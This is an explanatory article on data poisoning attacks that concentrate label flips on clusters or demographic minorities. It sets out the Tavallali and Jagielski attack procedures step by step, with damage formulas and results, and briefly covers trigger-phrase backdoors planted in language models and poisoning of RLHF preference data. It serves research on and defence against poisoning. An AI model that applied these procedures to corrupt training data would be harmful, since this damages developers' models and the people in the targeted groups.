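# Data poisoning attacks that exploit cluster structure and minority groups

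## Poisoned training data, clusters and minority groups

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data so that the model makes errors an attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need to alter the model directly. Some attacks spread the corruption over the whole dataset, while others concentrate it in one part, such as a cluster of similar examples or a small group of people, where the same number of changes corrupts a larger share of the data. For example, if an attacker changes 100 labels at random in a dataset of 10,000 examples, a group of 200 examples will have about two wrong labels, or 1%. If all 100 changes are made in that group, half of its labels will be wrong. Whether a model then fails on the group, and whether the attacker gains anything overall, depends on the model, the group and the attack.

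Most of the experiments concern classifiers. A classifier takes a description of something, its *features*, and assigns it one of a fixed list of labels. The features might be the pixels of a photograph and the label "truck", or the entries in a census record and the label "earns more than $50,000". The classifier learns from a *training set* of n examples, each a set of features paired with a label, by adjusting its internal numbers (parameters) until its predictions mostly match those labels. The developer then tests it on examples held back from training. The *test error* is the fraction of these it gets wrong, and the accuracy is the fraction it gets right. A model can do badly on correctly labelled test examples because it has learned to reproduce corrupted training labels perfectly.

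### How outsiders reach the training data

Developers of large models collect more data than anyone can check by hand, and much of it comes from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways an attacker can corrupt training data. The attacker can leave corrupted material on the web for a scraper to collect, or send it directly to a system that learns from what people submit, such as a spam filter or a chatbot. The attacker can also take part in federated learning, where many phones or other devices train on their own data and send updates to a central server, so whoever holds a device controls both the examples and the labels on it. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives two cases where an attacker would have needed only a few accounts or devices to add data. OpenAI trained its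 language model GPT-2 on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with, and Google trained word prediction on data from Android phones.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes poisoning as difficult to mount in the real world because it takes some control over training. Its catalogue of attacks on machine learning lists a few incidents. Users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to spoil Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of one family of ransomware to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from new data after release. The VirusTotal case comes closest to an attack on a group, since the target was a set of similar programs rather than a single file.

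Attackers use this access in different ways. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter the label alone, the features alone, or both. The last category includes examples invented from scratch. Most of the group attacks alter only the label, which is called *label flipping*. A flipped label can get into the training set in two ways. In *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021), the attacker relabels existing training examples, up to a fixed limit. The attacker in Jagielski and colleagues can't see or edit the training set but can add to it, and does so by taking examples of the group from a separate collection of similar data and giving them a wrong label.

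Adding poisoned examples suits an outsider, because relabelling existing ones requires write access to the label files. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) attacks a system that recognises vehicles by their sound and assumes the attacker has this access, perhaps as an insider or a compromised annotation vendor. Relabelling also has more effect per example, because each wrong label replaces a correct one.

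### What the attacker wants

In an availability attack, the attacker simply wants to make the model worse. Label flipping is an inefficient way to do this because, according to NIST, it may require poisoning a large percentage of the examples. Tavallali and colleagues cite earlier work on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, in which random flipping degraded accuracy once it reached about 40% of the labels.

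A targeted attack aims at particular inputs that the attacker has in mind beforehand. One that Goldblum and colleagues describe changes how a speech recogniser hears one person saying one digit. A *subpopulation attack* aims at a group, and it has to cause errors on members of the group that the attacker has never seen. Jagielski and colleagues place it on a scale between the other two, since a group of one is a targeted attack and a group that includes everybody is an availability attack. (Backdoor attacks are a separate matter. They make the model fail when an input carries a planted trigger, so somebody has to alter the input at the time of use.)

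An attacker can also target a group as a means of raising overall error. Tavallali and colleagues target small clusters because that seems the easiest way to do this, so any damage that spreads to other examples helps them. Jagielski and colleagues want errors in one group and as few as possible elsewhere, because damage to other examples may give the attack away.

### Clusters and minorities

A *cluster* is a set of examples that lie close together, and k-means is the usual way to find clusters. The user chooses a number k, and the algorithm places k centres among the data. It assigns every example to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until nothing changes. For example, five people might be aged 20, 22, 24, 60 and 64, with k = 2 and starting centres at 20 and 22. At first, only the 20-year-old belongs to the first centre, so the second centre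 moves to 42.5, the average of the other four ages. The people aged 22 and 24 are now closer to the first centre and switch to it. The centres then move to 22 and 62, and the algorithm stops because no one switches again.

K-means has no input that specifies what the clusters should mean. The clusters depend on k, the starting centres and, above all, the features. For photographs, closeness in raw pixels is a poor guide to what is in the picture, so Jagielski and colleagues cluster the numbers that a neural network computes internally from each image.

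A demographic minority, unlike a cluster, consists of people who share a recorded attribute, whether or not their features are similar. If a dataset of 10,000 people includes 500 members of a minority, spread evenly over 20 clusters of 500, each cluster holds 25 of them. An attacker who flips every label in one cluster then mislabels those 25 along with 475 other people.

Real clusters often match demographic groups only in part. When Jagielski and colleagues clustered photographs of faces, one cluster held mainly older white men. Another mixed bearded men with darker-skinned men, and perhaps some white men photographed in poor light. The network had grouped faces partly by features that aren't demographic, such as beards.

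A "minority" group drawn from demographic records may be small without being a racial minority. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, a short 2019 workshop paper with the same title as the later one, Jagielski, Hand and Oprea used census records to predict income. They formed groups from every combination of race, gender and education level, and kept those with 10 to 100 examples. Of the six groups that the attack damaged most, five consisted of white men with little education and one of highly educated white women. Tavallali and colleagues use "minority groups" to mean smaller clusters, so their results do not by themselves show that an attack falls hardest on people of any particular race, age or sex.

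### Measuring damage and cost

An attack on a group needs two measures of harm, one for the group and one for everything else. Write f for the model trained on clean data, f′ for the model trained on poisoned data, and G for the group. For a new example with features x and true label y, Jagielski and colleagues in effect define

Target damage = P(f′(x) ≠ y, given x in G) − P(f(x) ≠ y, given x in G)

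Collateral damage = P(f′(x) ≠ y, given x not in G) − P(f(x) ≠ y, given x not in G)

where P stands for probability. Target damage is thus the rise in test error on the group, and collateral damage is the rise in test error on the rest. In practice researchers estimate both from test examples.

Let m be the number of clean examples in the group before the attack, and w = m/n the group's share of the training set. If the group has the same share of the test data, then

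Rise in overall test error = w × target damage + (1 − w) × collateral damage

For a group with w = 2%, a target damage of 50 percentage points and no collateral damage, overall error rises by one percentage point. A developer who watches only overall accuracy could easily attribute that rise to chance.

Dahme reports that after 48 trucks in the training data were relabelled as cars, the model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The first figure is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the formula. Trucks made up about 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, unless the clean model already got most trucks wrong or the poisoned one happened to do better on other vehicles. Dahme also lists 192 relabelled trucks at the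 highest setting, but the training data contained only about 182. The general claim that overall accuracy can fall by no more than the group's share holds only if the poisoning doesn't also reduce accuracy on other groups.

Papers state the size of an attack as a number of examples, as a share of the training set, or as a *poison ratio* r, which is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones within the attacked group. An attack can look much larger or smaller depending on the measure. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that made language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on more text, so the same 250 documents made up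 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share is about twenty times smaller for the largest model, even though the attacker has to plant the same number of documents. In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues wrote that backdoors require a relatively large part of the data, such as 10% or 20%. Souly and colleagues did not study attacks on groups, so it is still unknown whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would also be enough for those attacks.

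For groups the poison ratio is often the most telling figure, because it describes the mix of labels that the model meets in that part of the data. Converting it to a share requires knowing whether the attacker adds or relabels. Take again the 10,000 examples with a group of 200:

| | Adding 200 examples | Relabelling 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples in the group | 200 | 100 |
| Clean examples left in the group | 200 | 100 |
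| Poison ratio r | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the original training set | 2% | 1% |

Adding takes r × m examples, or r × w as a share of the original set. Relabelling takes m × r/(1 + r) examples, or w × r/(1 + r) as a share. Relabelling therefore needs fewer examples by a factor of 1 + r, and the gap widens as the ratio rises. For a group of 200, r = 2 takes 400 added examples but only about 133 relabelled ones. Relabelling can never take more than the group's own share, because at that point no clean examples are left. However, the two methods may not do equal damage at the same ratio. In the table, the group has 400 training examples after the additions but still 200 after the relabelling, so it is larger relative to the rest of the data when examples are added.

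In a real dataset, poisoned examples can be a tiny share of the whole but a large share of one class. Dahme's 48 mislabelled trucks are 0.5% of about 9,600 recordings, but about 26% of the training trucks. About 134 trucks keep the right label, so r ≈ 48/134 ≈ 0.36.

### Where the idea came from

Jagielski, Hand and Oprea presented attacks on groups in 2019, at a workshop on AI in financial services at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Their paper already had the two damage formulas, and it compared groups drawn from recorded attributes with groups found by k-means. The attacks ranged from a third of the target group's size to twice its size. The largest attack they singled out added only 177 examples to a training set of 7,841, or 2.3%.

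Jagielski and Oprea then extended the work to images and text with two new co-authors. The security conference ACM CCS accepted the longer paper for 2021, according to course slides from Northeastern University. In February 2021, Tavallali and colleagues approached clusters through the study of mislabelled data. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet looked at label noise concentrated in clusters, although the workshop paper had covered poisoning k-means clusters fourteen months earlier. They proposed an attacker who relabels existing examples, starting with the clusters that are easiest to flip, to raise the error of the model as a whole.

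## Flipping labels one cluster at a time

Tavallali and colleagues build their attack on a simple classifier called a *synthetic reduced nearest neighbor*, or SRNN. It consists of K points, called centroids, each with one label, and it gives a new example the label of the nearest centroid. The attacker fits an SRNN to the training data to find its clusters, then calculates how many wrong labels it would take to change each centroid's label. The developer who later trains on the poisoned data may use a different kind of model. A version of the 2021 paper appeared at the image-processing conference ICIP in 2022.

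### How an SRNN finds clusters

K-means ignores labels and puts each centre at the average of its examples, whereas an SRNN's centroids are placed to make the fewest mistakes on the training labels. *Interpretable Synthetic Reduced Nearest Neighbor* (Tavallali, Tavallali and colleagues, 2020) proposed a training method that alternates between two steps, much as k-means does. In the assignment step, each example goes to its nearest centroid, and each centroid takes the most common label among its examples. In the update step, the centroids move one at a time.

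Moving a centroid is harder than in k-means, because the centroid can gain examples from any other centroid or lose examples to it. The method in *Expectation Maximization Algorithm for Optimization of Piecewise-constant Models and Their Applications* (Tavallali, 2021) considers two groups of examples: those that get the right label only if they belong to the centroid being moved, and those that get it only if they belong to a different one. It ignores the rest, because the move doesn't affect whether their labels are right. The search starts at the average position of the first group, gradually moves the centroid away from the second, and keeps the position with the fewest errors. Training error never rises from one round to the next, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the examples among the centroids, so the process must stop. It took around 20 rounds in Tavallali's experiments,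 but it can stop at an arrangement that is far from the best one.

A class often spans several clusters. Tavallali fitted 100 centroids, ten per class, to Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Some sandal centroids had high heels and others were flat. An attacker who changed the label of a high-heeled centroid would make the SRNN misclassify the sandals nearest to it, but the SRNN would still classify flat sandals correctly.

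### Why the best attack is hard to find

Suppose the attacker may change at most B labels. The most damaging choice is the solution to a problem with two levels:

At the outer level, the attacker chooses up to B training examples and a wrong label for each, to maximize the number of training examples that f′ misclassifies relative to their true labels.

Inner level: f′ is the SRNN with the fewest errors on the changed labels.

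The attacker has to train a model on each choice of labels to score it. With 10,000 examples and a budget of 100 label flips, there are more than 10²⁴¹ sets of examples to choose from, not counting the choice of wrong label for each example.

The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Tavallali and colleagues don't prove this but cite two earlier papers, including *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011). The SRNN problem is also hard because it includes the case where the budget is zero. The attacker then changes nothing, and solving the two-level problem means finding the lowest training error that any SRNN with K centroids can reach, which is already hard. Tavallali describes this fitting problem as NP-complete, citing a 2010 proof by A.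 V. Zukhba about choosing prototypes for nearest-neighbour classifiers.

Choosing which labels to flip can be computationally hard. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies attacks on the human preference data that developers use to tune language models, where flipping a label means recording that someone preferred the other of two answers. Each flip contributes a fixed vector, and the attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to a chosen target, or close to it. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general.

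The best labels to flip are sometimes easy to find even when there are a huge number of options. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) covers support vector machines for which one training setting is small enough that each prediction depends only on the sign of a weighted sum of the training labels, each +1 or −1. The attacker can reverse a prediction with the fewest possible flips by flipping the label that contributes most to it, then the next, until the sign changes. For example, if four labels contribute 5, 3, 2 and −1, the sum is 9, and flipping the first label alone brings it to −1. An attacker who wants to raise the error of a whole model, rather than change a single prediction, usually has no such shortcut.

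Researchers therefore use approximations. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) first lets each flip take any value between 0 and 1, which avoids the hard yes-or-no problem. It then flips the labels with the largest values, up to the budget. The attack in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) flips one label at a time, choosing the best one available at each step. Tavallali and colleagues object to the amount of computation in an earlier attack, which trained a new model after each poisoned example. Their attack trains one SRNN, at the start.

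### The attack step by step

1. The attacker fits an SRNN to the clean training data.
2. The attacker freezes the centroids, so that every example stays in its cluster whatever happens to the labels.
3. Each cluster gets a price, which is half its examples (rounded down) plus one.
4. The attacker takes clusters in order of price, cheapest first, until the next one would break the budget.
5. In each of these clusters, the attacker picks half the examples plus one at random and gives them the cluster's least frequent label.

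Once the centroids are frozen, relabelling can change only the label that each centroid takes from its cluster. If more than half the examples in a cluster have the same wrong label, the centroid takes that label. In a pure cluster of 100 examples, where all start with the same correct label, 49 flips change none of the SRNN's predictions, while 51 flips make it misclassify all 100. The poison ratio at that point is 51/49, or about 1.04. If the attacker instead flipped 5% of the labels in each pure cluster, no centroid would change its label.

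The instruction to use the least frequent label is ambiguous for a pure cluster, because all the labels absent from it tie for least frequent. Tavallali and colleagues do not say which of them to use. The choice does not affect the number of errors a frozen SRNN makes.

The attack is fast. If each example has D features, fitting the SRNN takes time proportional to n × D × K. Scoring and relabelling the clusters take time proportional to n, and sorting them by score takes time proportional to K log K. Fitting therefore takes nearly all the time, and that time grows linearly with the size of the training set. In the chapter on fitting, Tavallali also multiplies the fitting time by the number of small steps each centroid takes when it moves.

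The fourth step is meant to solve a much simpler problem than the original one:

Choose a set of clusters with the largest total price, while keeping that total below B.

This is a form of the subset-sum problem, which is to pick numbers from a list so that their total is as large as possible without passing a limit. Subset-sum is NP-hard when the numbers can be enormous, but here no cluster needs many more than n/2 flips. Dynamic programming can solve the problem exactly in about K × B steps by building a table of all the totals that sets of clusters can reach. Tavallali and colleagues mention this option, but they also describe taking the clusters that need the fewest flips first as a way to solve the problem.

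Tavallali's experiments used budgets of 5% and 10% of the labels, and some of the attacks used 30 centroids. With 30 centroids, the average cluster holds 3.3% of the examples, and attacking it requires flipping about 1.7% of all labels. A 5% budget is therefore enough for roughly three clusters of average size, or more if some are small.

### At most two errors per flip

Tavallali and colleagues prove that, with frozen centroids, the attack can add at most 2B errors on the training set. Take a cluster with m examples. At worst, the SRNN classified all of them correctly before the attack and misclassifies all of them afterwards, which adds m errors. The price of the cluster is more than m/2, so

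Errors added in the cluster ≤ m < 2 × price

Because the centroids are frozen, the errors in one cluster do not depend on what happens in another, and the attacker can add up the clusters:

Total errors added < 2 × total price ≤ 2B

The published proof uses exactly m/2 flips for a cluster of m points, which would leave the wrong label tied with the correct one in a pure cluster of even size. Breaking the tie takes one more flip, which slightly lowers the number of errors per flip, so the bound of two errors per flip still holds. Flipping 5% of the training labels can therefore raise training error by at most 10 percentage points, and flipping 10% can raise it by at most 20. The abstract's claim that the attack can increase error "up to two times" refers to this ratio of errors to flips, not to a doubling of the model's error rate.

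The result is an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee any damage. It also assumes that the attacker and the developer use the same fixed centroids, but a real developer fits a model to the poisoned labels, which may move the centroids. To imitate an attacker who knows the right centroids, Tavallali and colleagues fitted the attack's SRNN to 80% of each dataset. In the main experiments on three of the four datasets, the attacked models learned from only 20%.

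The same ceiling holds without frozen centroids if training always finds the model with the fewest errors. Let E(f) be the number of training examples that a model f gets wrong according to the true labels, and E′(f) the number it gets wrong according to the poisoned ones. Changing B labels can change any model's count by at most B. If f is the model from clean data and f′ makes the fewest errors on the poisoned labels, then

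E(f′) ≤ E′(f′) + B ≤ E′(f) + B ≤ E(f) + 2B

The middle step holds because f′ fits the poisoned labels at least as well as f does. The argument doesn't depend on clusters, so the factor-of-two limit applies to any label flipping against such a learner. An attacker can get close to this limit by targeting clusters, but scattering the same number of flips may add no errors.

However, practical training methods rarely find the model with the fewest errors. The SRNN's method only approximates it, and many other classifiers minimise a different quantity. Against those learners, a flip could in principle cause more than two errors.

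Both bounds are also limited to errors on the training examples, but the attacker cares about errors on new ones. If a cluster has only ten training examples, its share of the training set could be quite different from the share of new examples that fall near its centroid.

### Price and return

Tavallali and colleagues conclude that small clusters are the more efficient target for an attacker with a limited budget. For pure clusters and frozen centroids, this is easy to check:

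| Examples in the cluster | Flips needed | Errors added | Errors per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 51 | 100 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 1,000 | 2.00 |

The cluster of 10 takes far fewer flips to capture than the other two, but it yields the fewest errors per flip. This is because the extra flip needed to break the tie is one of 6 flips in the cluster of 10, but only one of 501 in the cluster of 1,000. An attacker who wants 100 errors can get them with 51 flips in one cluster of 100, or with 60 flips across ten clusters of 10.

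Small clusters have no advantage in the simplified selection problem either. The objective is to maximize the total number of flips needed to capture the chosen clusters, so the best set is the one that uses the most of the budget. Starting with the clusters that need the fewest flips can leave most of the budget unused. Suppose the training set consists of the three clusters in the table and the attacker can flip 510 labels. Under this rule, the attacker captures the clusters of 10 and 100 with 57 flips, then stops because the third needs more than the remaining 453. This adds 110 errors. Capturing the clusters of 1,000 and 10 instead takes 507 flips and adds 1,010 errors.

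This example is extreme because the clusters differ so much in size. When they are all small compared with the budget, taking them in any order leaves little of it unused. Still, repeatedly taking the largest cluster that fits in the remaining budget always uses at least half as much budget as the best possible set, while taking the smallest first has no such guarantee.

The claim is therefore right that small clusters take fewer label changes to capture. Someone who can change only ten labels can capture the cluster of 10 and neither of the others. Small clusters are also the better choice for an attacker who wants to make as many different clusters as possible fail, or to make one particular small group fail regardless of overall error. But Tavallali and colleagues state the attacker's goal as raising the model's total error, and by this arithmetic large clusters are slightly better for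 that goal.

Small clusters could still be the better target against real models, which don't have frozen centroids. In the experiments, the attack usually produced higher test error than random flips or flips near the decision boundary, but the experiments did not include a version that started with the largest clusters. Any advantage may therefore come from concentrating the flips in clusters of any size, rather than from targeting small ones.

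### Clusters with mixed labels

Real clusters often contain more than one label, and then the half-plus-one rule can waste much of the budget. For example, if a cluster has 60 examples of label A and 40 of label B, all correctly labelled, the centroid takes label A, so the SRNN already misclassifies the 40 B examples.

Changing the centroid's label takes the fewest flips if the attacker turns A labels into B labels. After 11 flips there are 49 A labels and 51 B labels, so the centroid switches to B. The SRNN now gets the 60 A examples wrong and the 40 B examples right, which is 20 more errors than before the attack. If the attacker instead follows the half-plus-one rule with a third label, C, the attack takes 51 flips. The SRNN then gets all 100 examples wrong, which is 60 more errors than before the attack.

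Label C only has to be more common than each of the other labels, so it doesn't need a majority. The attacker can do the same damage with 34 flips by relabeling 27 of the A examples and 7 of the B examples as C, which leaves the cluster with 33 A labels, 33 B labels and 34 C labels.

| Method | Flips | Errors added | Errors per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to B | 11 | 20 | 1.82 |
| Switch to C, half plus one | 51 | 60 | 1.18 |
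| Switch to C, fewest flips | 34 | 60 | 1.76 |

The rule does even worse when A and B are the only labels in the dataset, as in spam filtering. The least frequent label is then B, and about 20 of the 51 randomly chosen examples already have it. The attacker therefore changes about 31 labels to cause the 20 errors that 11 well-chosen flips would have caused.

To switch a cluster to its second most common label, the attacker must overcome the most common label's lead over it. Each flip changes one of the most common labels to the second most common, which narrows the lead by two. The number of flips needed is therefore half the lead (rounded down) plus one, and the number of errors added equals the lead. The mixed cluster has a lead of 20, so switching it takes 11 flips and adds 20 errors, the same as for a pure cluster of 20.

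A large cluster can therefore take fewer flips to capture than a small one. A cluster of 1,000 split 501 to 499 takes two flips, while a pure cluster of 10 takes six. But capturing the large cluster adds only two errors, so the cluster that needs the fewest flips can again be a poor target.

An attacker could avoid these problems while keeping the centroids frozen. For each cluster, the attacker would list the fewest flips needed to reach each wrong label and the errors each switch would add. Dynamic programming could then find the combination of switches that adds the most errors within the budget.

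## Attacking one chosen group

In the longer paper by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker needs a rule for deciding which examples belong to the chosen group and a set of poisoned examples that make the model misclassify new members of that group.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker does not have the training set, but has *auxiliary data* (a separate sample from the same source) and enough computing power to train a similar model on it. In their experiments, Jagielski and colleagues split each public dataset into three non-overlapping parts for the developer, the attacker and testing. With CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the developer and the attacker each got 25,000 images.

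In the experiments, the attacker and the developer hold parts of the same dataset, so a group that makes up 2% of one part makes up about 2% of the other. Real attackers would rarely have such a good substitute for the training set. If they collect data elsewhere, the clusters they find may match the developer's data less well.

The paper calls this a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows nothing about the inside of the developer's model. Severi and Oprea, two of the paper's authors, call it gray-box in their lecture notes *Poisoning attacks* (2021), because in most of the experiments the attacker knows the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) but not its trained parameters.

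An attacker who wants a particular poison ratio r also needs to know m, the number of clean group members in the training set. In the 2019 workshop experiments, Jagielski and colleagues counted these members directly to compare attacks of equal strength. A real attacker would have to estimate m from the group's share of the auxiliary data and a guess at the size of the training set.

### Two ways to pick a group

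A *filter function* returns 1 if an example belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. The choice of filter matters because some groups are hard to separate from the rest of the data. For example, a linear classifier separates two classes with a straight line. If a group lies at the edge of its class, a slightly different line can misclassify it and little else. If the group lies in the middle of its class, any line that misclassifies it also misclassifies many other examples.

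*FeatureMatch* selects everyone with a given combination of recorded attributes, such as Black men. On UCI Adult, the census data from the workshop paper, the attributes are again race, gender and education. On UTKFace, a set of about 20,000 photographs of faces, the classifier predicts gender and the attacker selects people by race and one of four age bands. The developer's model takes only pixels as input, so only the attacker needs the race and age records. If no records exist, the attacker can create them by hand, for example by noting the colour of each car.

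*ClusterMatch* needs no such records:

1. The attacker trains a neural network on the auxiliary data.
2. The attacker runs each auxiliary example through the network and records the numbers that one of its later layers computes. These numbers are the network's *representation* of the example.
3. The attacker shortens each list of numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, ten numbers per image remain.
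4. The attacker runs k-means on the shortened lists, with k = 100, and picks one cluster.

The filter runs a new example through the same network and PCA, and assigns it to the group if the chosen cluster's centre is the nearest.

Jagielski and colleagues tested which layer gives the most vulnerable clusters, using a small network on CIFAR-10. When they clustered the raw pixels, target damage averaged 18.7% over the five most damaged clusters. It was 29.0% with the first layer, 31.3% with the second, 30.5% with the third and 32.7% with the last. Most of the increase comes from the first layer, and damage dips slightly at the third, although the researchers describe the increase as monotonic. Later layers may help because they group images of the same class, so a single wrong label is wrong for nearly the whole cluster.

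Varying the number of clusters between 50 and 400 made little difference. But with 400, some clusters had no members in the test set, so nobody could measure the damage to them.

### Making the poisoned examples

The attacker gives all r × m poisoned examples the same wrong label, choosing the one that gives the highest *loss*. Loss is the quantity that training is designed to reduce, and it is high when the model assigns a low probability to an example's label. With two classes, there is only one wrong label.

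The workshop version flipped each example's label instead, which works less well on mixed groups. Suppose a group of 100 has 70 examples of label A and 30 of label B, and the attacker adds another 100 examples with the same mix. Flipping the labels of the added examples adds 30 As and 70 Bs, which leaves the group evenly split. Labelling all the added examples B leaves 70 As and 130 Bs.

Target damage includes any wrong answer, but an attacker can also aim for a particular one. For example, *(A)iSpy* (2026), which studies attacks on machine learning infrastructure, describes making a model classify green cars as birds while it stays accurate on everything else. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) uses the subpopulation attack to test whether poisoning defences conflict with methods that protect accuracy on small groups.

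### Damage to small models

Jagielski and colleagues first attacked models in which training adjusts relatively few parameters. They trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 from scratch, and a network with a single layer of ten units between input and output on UCI Adult. For UTKFace, they retrained only the last layer of VGG-16, an image network already trained on a large photo collection. For IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model sorts into positive and negative, they retrained only the final parts of the language model BERT.

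The table gives target damage from ClusterMatch with flipped labels, in percentage points, averaged over the one, five or ten most damaged clusters. The last column is the average number of clean training examples in those clusters.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Clusters averaged | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | Cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 1 | 23.6 | 34.8 | 53.5 | 127 |
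| | | 5 | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 121 |
| | | 10 | 13.6 | 29.7 | 41.8 | 112 |
| UCI Adult | 83.7% | 1 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 48 |
| | | 5 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 45 |
| | | 10 | 12.1 | 24.0 | 22.4 | 41 |
| UTKFace | 84.6% | 1 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 55.6 | 40 |
| | | 5 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 48 |
| | | 10 | 7.3 | 12.8 | 29.4 | 61 |
| IMDB | 88.9% | 1 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 20.3 | 207 |
| | | 5 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 171 |
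| | | 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 158 |

On IMDB, Jagielski and colleagues attacked only a sample of the clusters to save computing time, so they may have missed more vulnerable ones.

At r = 2, two thirds of a cluster's labels are wrong. If the cluster started out pure, an SRNN with frozen centroids would misclassify all of it. The networks in these experiments still classified many of its members correctly, and no group fell to zero accuracy. The networks evidently didn't classify each cluster by a simple majority of its own labels.

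More poison usually did more damage, but on UCI Adult the average damage over ten clusters fell slightly when r rose from 1 to 2. Jagielski and colleagues attribute such reversals to the unpredictability of training neural networks, and they saw none with models that have a single best solution.

These results all come from the most damaged clusters, identified after the attack, so a typical cluster suffered less. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements also inflates the average. If the poison had no effect and measured damage in 100 clusters varied by chance around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the five highest would still average about 10 points, close to the 9.4 points for UTKFace at r = 0.5. A UTKFace cluster with 40 training photographs has only about 35 in the test set, so a single test photograph can change the measured damage by nearly 3 points.

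The tables lack a useful baseline, the same average for models retrained on clean data. Still, chance would affect every poison ratio about equally, so it can't explain why damage on UTKFace rose from 9.4 to 33.5 points as the attacker added more poison.

An attacker also has to choose a cluster before the developer trains the model. The attacker could test the clusters in the auxiliary data by poisoning each in turn and training a model each time. With 100 clusters, that takes at least 100 training runs, and the most vulnerable cluster in these tests might not be the most vulnerable in the developer's model.

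### Errors outside the group

For attacks on the five most damaged clusters at r = 1, collateral damage averaged 1.4 percentage points on both CIFAR-10 and UCI Adult, and 0.3 on UTKFace. On IMDB it was −0.29, so the model did slightly better outside the attacked clusters than before.

Collateral damage applies to almost the entire test set, so even a small rate adds many errors. The average CIFAR-10 cluster in this group has 121 of the 25,000 training images, or about 0.5%. In a test set of 10,000 images with the same proportions, target damage of 32.7 points would add about 16 errors in the cluster, while collateral damage of 1.4 points would add about 139 elsewhere. Roughly nine out of ten new errors would therefore fall outside the targeted cluster.

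The negative figure for IMDB suggests that some of these errors may come from ordinary variation between training runs rather than from the poison. If they do come from the poison, the CIFAR-10 attack is much less precise than the damage to the target cluster alone implies. A developer measuring overall accuracy would see a fall of about 1.5 points, almost none of it from the attacked cluster.

### Clusters against recorded attributes

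Jagielski and colleagues conclude that ClusterMatch is nearly always more effective than FeatureMatch. The figures support this at r = 2, but the results at lower ratios are less consistent. The table compares target damage averaged over the five most damaged groups:

| Dataset | Filter | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | FeatureMatch | 14.3 | 21.0 | 19.5 |
| UCI Adult | ClusterMatch | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |
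| UTKFace | FeatureMatch | 9.4 | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| UTKFace | ClusterMatch | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 |

The UTKFace comparison is also biased towards ClusterMatch. FeatureMatch has at most 20 groups, from five racial categories and four age bands, while ClusterMatch has 100. The five most damaged of 100 groups will tend to show more damage than the five most damaged of 20, even if the groups are equally vulnerable on average.

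The 2019 workshop experiments give a fairer comparison because the 31 clusters and 35 attribute groups were similar in size. Jagielski and colleagues clustered the census features directly, without a neural network. At r = 1, the six most damaged clusters lost an average of 42.7 points of accuracy, against 16.9 for the six most damaged attribute groups. In one cluster of 47 people, accuracy fell from 100% to 7.7% after the attacker added 78 examples, just under 1% of the training set. The six-group averages for collateral damage reached 2.4 points with clusters and 1.4 with attribute groups.

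Clusters are probably easier to target than demographic groups because a cluster's members have similar features, so what a model learns from the poisoned examples carries over to the other members. People who share a race, gender and education level may differ in every other respect. But an attacker who wants to harm a particular group of people can't simply switch to a cluster, because there may be none that matches the group.

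### Clusters from a different network

If attackers don't know the developer's architecture, they have to find the clusters with a different network. Jagielski and colleagues tested this by finding clusters with ResNet-50, an image network, and attacking a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, this time with all its layers retrained. Target damage was about 15 to 16 points for most clusters, with no more than 2 points of collateral damage. When the attacker used VGG-16 to find the clusters, the five most damaged clusters lost about 62 points at r = 1.

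The attack still works without knowledge of the architecture, but it loses most of its strength. Quadrupling the number of poisoned examples, from r = 0.5 to r = 2, raised the average damage over the five most damaged clusters only from 15.9 to 16.1 points. Perhaps the two networks group images differently, so that VGG-16 learned the wrong label for only part of each ResNet-50 cluster. Jagielski and colleagues tested only one pair of networks, so other pairs could give quite different results.

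### Changing the pixels as well as the label

When the poisoned examples are images, the attacker can adjust their pixels as well as flip their labels, so that each one does more damage. This is harder with census records or text because their features can't change by tiny amounts.

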